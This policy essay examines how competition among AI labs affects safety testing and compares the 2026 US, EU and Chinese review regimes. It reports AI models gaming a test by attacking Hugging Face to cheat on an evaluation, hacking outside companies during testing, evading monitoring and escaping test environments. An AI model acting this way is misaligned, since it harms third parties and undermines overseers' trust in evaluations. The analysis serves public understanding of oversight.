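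OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to its delays and said it might hold back even when doing so was costly. Its spokesperson added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The companies had not released these models at the time of the report, which is some evidence that safety concerns can still stop a launch, even in a close race. But a lab can gain a lot from a model without selling it, for example by using it to write code or do research. Testing before release does not address the risks of internal use, as METR pointed out in its report on GPT-4.5. If labs increasingly compete through private models, the release date will become a less useful deadline for testing.

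### Break-ins during testing

Many of the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems happened while the labs were still testing the models, so they are better evidence of how the labs ran their tests than of rushed releases.

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off and that its monitoring failed to flag the agents' actions. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that also lacked the monitoring and filters Anthropic uses on its public versions. Meta said a similar break-in happened because an outside testing company had mistakenly left Meta's model connected to the internet, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

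Testers have good reason to switch off some safeguards. They can't measure how well a model could write an attack if it refuses to write one, and a criminal might later find a way around the refusals. But testers can turn off the refusals and still monitor the model and cut it off from the internet. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. Tests it ran afterward suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

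The companies have blamed the incidents on missing safeguards, faulty set-ups and the models' own behaviour, but not on a shortened schedule. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, came closest to linking them to haste when he told reporters that "not doing enough red teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) was potentially a factor in some of them. He did not say which ones, and a lab can do too little red-teaming without being in a hurry.

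Some circumstantial evidence suggests that competition weakens safety work at AI labs. OpenAI says that securing its research systems after the attack led to "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a lab in a race had a motive to postpone that work. No published evidence from AI labs is as direct as the Boeing minutes.

### The GPT-4o launch

The most direct evidence that competition shortened an AI lab's safety tests comes from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that summer that OpenAI's safety staff had squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Wall Street Journal later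 reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's event.

This supports the first of the three links, from rivalry to shorter testing, although the evidence comes from employees' accounts to reporters, not internal documents. The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses on competitors are consistent with the same link, but the pauses of 2026 show that labs don't always give in to competitive pressure.

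There is much less evidence for the second link, that shorter testing lets more defects through. The Wall Street Journal reported that a further analysis after launch found GPT-4o was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed, and that some employees thought more testing time would have allowed the company to catch this. But the system card OpenAI published in August rated the model's persuasiveness as a medium risk, which the company's rules permitted. To test the link, researchers would need to compare the faults later found in models that had short and long tests, and the published testing periods are too few and too inconsistent for that.

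The third link, from escaped defects to injury, is now before the courts. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company compressed months of safety testing into a week to beat Google, and that GPT-4o encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. The parents' allegations cover all three links. To succeed on that theory, they would have to show that a longer test would have found the fault and that OpenAI would then have fixed it.

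The break-ins are clearer evidence that faulty AI models can harm outsiders, because the companies confirmed that their models had entered real systems. The models did this damage during testing, so better isolation and monitoring might have prevented it, but a longer wait before release would not have.

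## The review rules AI labs now face

AI labs now face several kinds of outside review. Most are voluntary, and most are new in 2026. In other industries, review rules did more to prevent shortcuts when they covered every serious rival, gave testers enough time to find faults, kept firms from choosing their own testers, and let someone block a release. Publication matters too, because without it outsiders can't tell whether anyone did the review. The table compares the main arrangements as of early December 2026.

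| Arrangement | Who must take part | Time for review | Who chooses the tester | Who can stop a release | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal review | Nobody | At most 30 days | Government | Nobody, under the order itself | The order. The framework was still secret in October |
| US testing agreements | Labs that sign one | No published minimum | Government | The lab | Some evaluations |
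| White House accord | Nobody, though six companies signed | None set | The company | The company | The commitments, but not necessarily the audits |
| EU AI Act | Every lab that sells in the EU | 20 business days suggested | Usually the lab | European Commission | Some summaries |
| Chinese registration | Services offered to the Chinese public | No fixed time | The company, then the regulator | The regulator | List of registered services |

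### From 90 days to "up to 30"

In May 2026, the Trump administration was drafting an executive order that would ask labs to show the government their most capable models before release. One draft included a 90-day review, while some companies were pushing for about 14 days, according to *White House to Propose Voluntary Pre-Review of Advanced AI Models* (2026), a news-agency story based on CNN's reporting. Ball and Frazier (2026) had suggested two or three weeks in *Kicking the Tires*.

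The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. President Trump signed the order on 2 June, with the review period cut to 30 days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the two versions nearly identical, so the shorter review period may have been the main change.

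The earlier stopping model shows why companies cared about the length of the wait. With the same hypothetical rival (h = 0.20 a month), a lab that waited alone would have about a 9% chance of releasing second after 14 days, 18% after 30 days and 45% after 90 days. If every rival had to wait equally long, none would lose its place. The administration was therefore asking labs to accept a risk that a compulsory rule would have largely removed.

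Thirty days is long enough to include the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, while 14 days would cover only half of them. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a lab could offer three days and still comply. That makes the order more like the FDA's review clocks than the waiting rule for COVID-19 vaccines, which set a minimum.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and they could include operators of critical infrastructure. The 30 days of government access therefore come before the partners'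 access, and the public may have to wait longer. The order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance. It also covers only cyber risks, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help somebody make a biological weapon would not qualify.

The details are in a framework that the administration has not published. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies on 4 August. Later that month, an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments. By then,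 Anthropic had declined to give the UK AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1, but outsiders can't tell whether the framework played any part in that decision.

In September, 28 groups, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret, but says that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Secrecy also weakens the framework as a shared waiting period, because a lab is more likely to hold back a model if it can see its rivals doing the same.

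### Restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

The government has shown that it can restrict a model even though its review is voluntary. Forlini reports that in June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by imposing export controls on them, then worked with the company to improve security before the models became available again. It also worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 debuted on 9 July, though Forlini gives less detail about that case and does not mention export controls.

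A month before the Anthropic case, Ball and Frazier argued that the president had no clear authority to make labs submit to vetting. They listed three statutes, including the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry towards national defence, and doubted that any of them would provide it. Their list did not include export controls. The threat of losing customers under these controls gives a lab a strong reason to let others test its model, even though the controls do not require it to. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

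For a release race, it matters most whether the next lab would get the same treatment. The June controls applied to one company's models while its rivals could go on selling theirs, as in the two-firm example where only Firm A must wait. Published criteria would reassure a lab that its competitors face the same risk. A lab also has less reason to look for safety problems if it expects the government to act on them, unless someone else runs the tests.

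The government can run some tests itself. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release. It also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Labs don't choose CAISI from among competing evaluators, and it doesn't lose income if they leave, so it avoids the worst problem that the Gujarat audit experiment exposed. Its independence from politics is less secure. Axios notes that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the director's job after four days, and that the announcement of the new agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

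### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (part of SpaceX) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei said it was only "a start".

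An oversight committee could be useful because executives can overrule an internal team. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company. Some months later, its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. A committee that hears directly from the team and the auditor would at least learn of such warnings. Boeing's chief engineer approved a more powerful MCAS without knowing about the alarming simulator result, so telling the right person about a problem has some value even if nobody outside the company can compel a response.

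The accord had no deadlines until the government's new AI task force met the companies on 3 December. The task force had already told labs in October to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The new dates appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
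- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The companies are free to miss these dates, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could also start a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, includes controls to stop models from accessing other systems "in unexpected ways". These controls address the break-ins of 2026 more directly than a longer wait before release would.

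The accord is weakest on the choice of auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or keep its riskiest systems outside the scope of the audit. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the evidence from Gujarat and car inspections supports the objection. The accord lets each lab choose its own auditor and does not provide for random assignment, a common fund or repeat checks. An industry body like the nuclear operators' institute could supply some of these, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

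### Rules in Europe and China

Of the American and European arrangements, only the EU's AI Act binds every major lab, because it covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mostly apply after a launch, since a lab does not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

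A code of practice explains how labs can comply with the Act. It expects them to bring in qualified outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the lab can't find anyone suitable. The code suggests 20 business days for an evaluation, but this is not a binding minimum. The lab normally chooses the evaluator, although the Commission can appoint its own experts. Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

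The Commission may soon use its powers. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over AI agents that had escaped from test environments. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers had argued that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

China comes closest to requiring permission. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The regulator can withhold registration, so a company can't just wait out a fixed period. But the tests focus heavily on politically forbidden content, so they are a poor check of a model's ability to hack or deceive. The rules also exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering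 them to the Chinese public.

None of these systems covers the whole race. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has argued for international institutions that would, including one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor unsafe projects. Its inspectors would first need agreed standards. Such a body could make it easier for countries to verify each other's restraint, but it would depend on governments' cooperation, as the nuclear agency does, because that agency can't shut down a reactor or force a country to join.

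### How much the accord could slow the race

A shared test or audit makes it harder for labs to gain time by cutting that check, but they can still compete on how fast they build the next model. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models this competition and splits the pressure to race into three parts. A lab wants its reward sooner, it bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and it wants to beat rivals to a commercial prize.

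In the model, three labs advance from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Faster progress leaves less time to learn about safety, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the rewards of all three.

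A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month reduces the danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total reward. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the danger to other labs for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for 7.5. If one rule set the same pace for all three labs, the threshold would be 0.25%, because they would share the danger and none could take the prize from another by hurrying.

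| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common-rule pace | 35% at each of the other two | 57% |
| All three raise safety research from 5% to 25% | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Labs race for a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
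| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its pace. Audits could still lower the risk if they led to more safety research. But labs would respond by speeding up, and even five times as much safety research would reduce the risk only from 75% to 54%.

The contest appears to matter most, but how much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule it explains depends on whether it or the shared danger is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, and removing it second closes 39%, for an average of 65%. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%.

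These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% risk and the 18-month race come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that labs would spend half their computing power on research and chose κ to produce that share, so the speed of the race is an input. If the risk of catastrophe is below about 12%, no value of κ produces that share. The paper cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, but those estimates are not for a race at full speed.

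The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race and what customers gain from better AI. This helps explain why its ideal common rule almost stops research for nearly six years, a step no government has proposed. The version with a 12-month limit is more realistic and still does better than the extra safety research. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that rules on testing can make a race less dangerous without removing labs' reason to race.

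### The antitrust suit and the debate over a waiver

Labs that agreed on a common pace without government backing could be sued. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so labs could discuss safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

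American law generally requires the plaintiffs to show that the labs agreed to act together. Similar speeches are not enough, because companies can reach the same opinion separately. If the labs did agree to slow down, customers could argue that the agreement had deprived them of better products, much as the US government accused carmakers of holding back pollution controls. An agreement on minimum tests, like the nuclear operators' standards, is easier to defend.

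Gan cites a law firm's warning that the accord itself may raise antitrust concerns because its signatories meet regularly to discuss standards. Under existing guidance, American authorities judge many joint research and standards projects by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the damage to competition instead of banning the projects outright.

A waiver would offer more certainty but might also protect talks about prices or keeping out smaller rivals. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported in November that most of the antitrust experts who answered its questions opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. The Defense Production Act may offer a middle course. Ball and Frazier note that it lets the government set up voluntary arrangements that might otherwise break antitrust law.

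### Internal use and published weights

An AI lab can use an unreleased model to write code and do research while the model is under review. If the model made the lab's researchers 20% faster, they would do 108 days' work during a 90-day review. Drug companies and aircraft makers don't get this benefit, because an unapproved medicine or a grounded aircraft doesn't help them design the next one.

This weakens rules tied to release, especially the American review and Chinese registration. A waiting period that applied to every lab would still stop labs from gaining customers by launching early, but they could keep racing with models they don't release. A long wait might encourage this by making internal use more attractive. European law has a similar gap because it mainly covers models on the market and doesn't always apply to a model used only internally.

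The accord is less vulnerable because its controls also apply during training. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. Neither the accord nor SB 53 makes a lab wait for outside approval before it uses a model internally.

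A lab can't recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can keep running the model, share copies or remove its safeguards. When doctors found blood clots in people who had received Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, federal agencies could recommend a pause in its use, but a lab that discovers a dangerous ability in a downloadable model can only stop distributing it and warn people.

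Publishing a model's weights most weakens the powers that authorities use after release, such as the EU's power to restrict a model or the American export controls of June 2026. Those controls could take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market only because Anthropic had not published their weights. An audit that finishes after the weights are published would also come too late to withdraw the model. Pre-release review is therefore much more valuable for downloadable models, and it makes sense to allow more time to review them than to review models that the lab can switch off.

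In Gan's model, if all labs publish every research finding immediately, they slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none can get ahead. But real labs publish late and keep much of their work private, and the model leaves out foreign rivals and criminals who might use what they publish. The result is therefore a weak argument for releasing the weights of a potentially dangerous model.

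### The case against mandatory review

The Trump administration argues that American companies lead the world in AI and that the government should work with them and "not stifle them". The White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasts this approach with the previous administration's "top-down" one. According to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026), the vice president defended the same approach when the accord appeared. The approach reflects a fear of losing a race with China, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* traces to the administration's July 2025 plan.

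On this view, delay is dangerous because hospitals, banks and utilities need strong AI tools to find their own security flaws before attackers do. If American labs have to hold such tools back and foreign labs don't, defenders have to go without them while they wait. How much this matters depends on how far ahead American labs are. A 30-day review would use up a sixth of a six-month lead, and a 90-day review would use up half. The June order would reduce the harm from waiting by giving chosen defenders access before the public, though only after the government's review.

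Opponents of compulsory rules also doubt that governments know what to test. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a critique of one proposed federal regime, objects that even cyber and biological risks lack agreed evaluation methods, and that CAISI would have to develop them with the companies it was measuring. It also says the proposal never defines "severe risk", although much of the proposal depends on that term. The difficulty is real, since METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol. But it affects voluntary reviews just as much, and it is a better argument for funding independent research on tests than for letting each lab decide alone.

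Compulsory review could also protect the largest companies from competition. They can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more customers, and they have the contacts to influence the rules. Limiting the requirement to the most capable models would spare most small developers, but not a newcomer that built such a model.

Finally, a government that can block a release might abuse that power, for example by favouring companies that support it. The FDA's voucher programme drew similar complaints that politics influenced the choice of drugs. But the government has already used export controls to remove AI models from sale, and the review framework it adopted later was still secret in mid-October. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would give officials more formal power but could leave them less room to use it arbitrarily.
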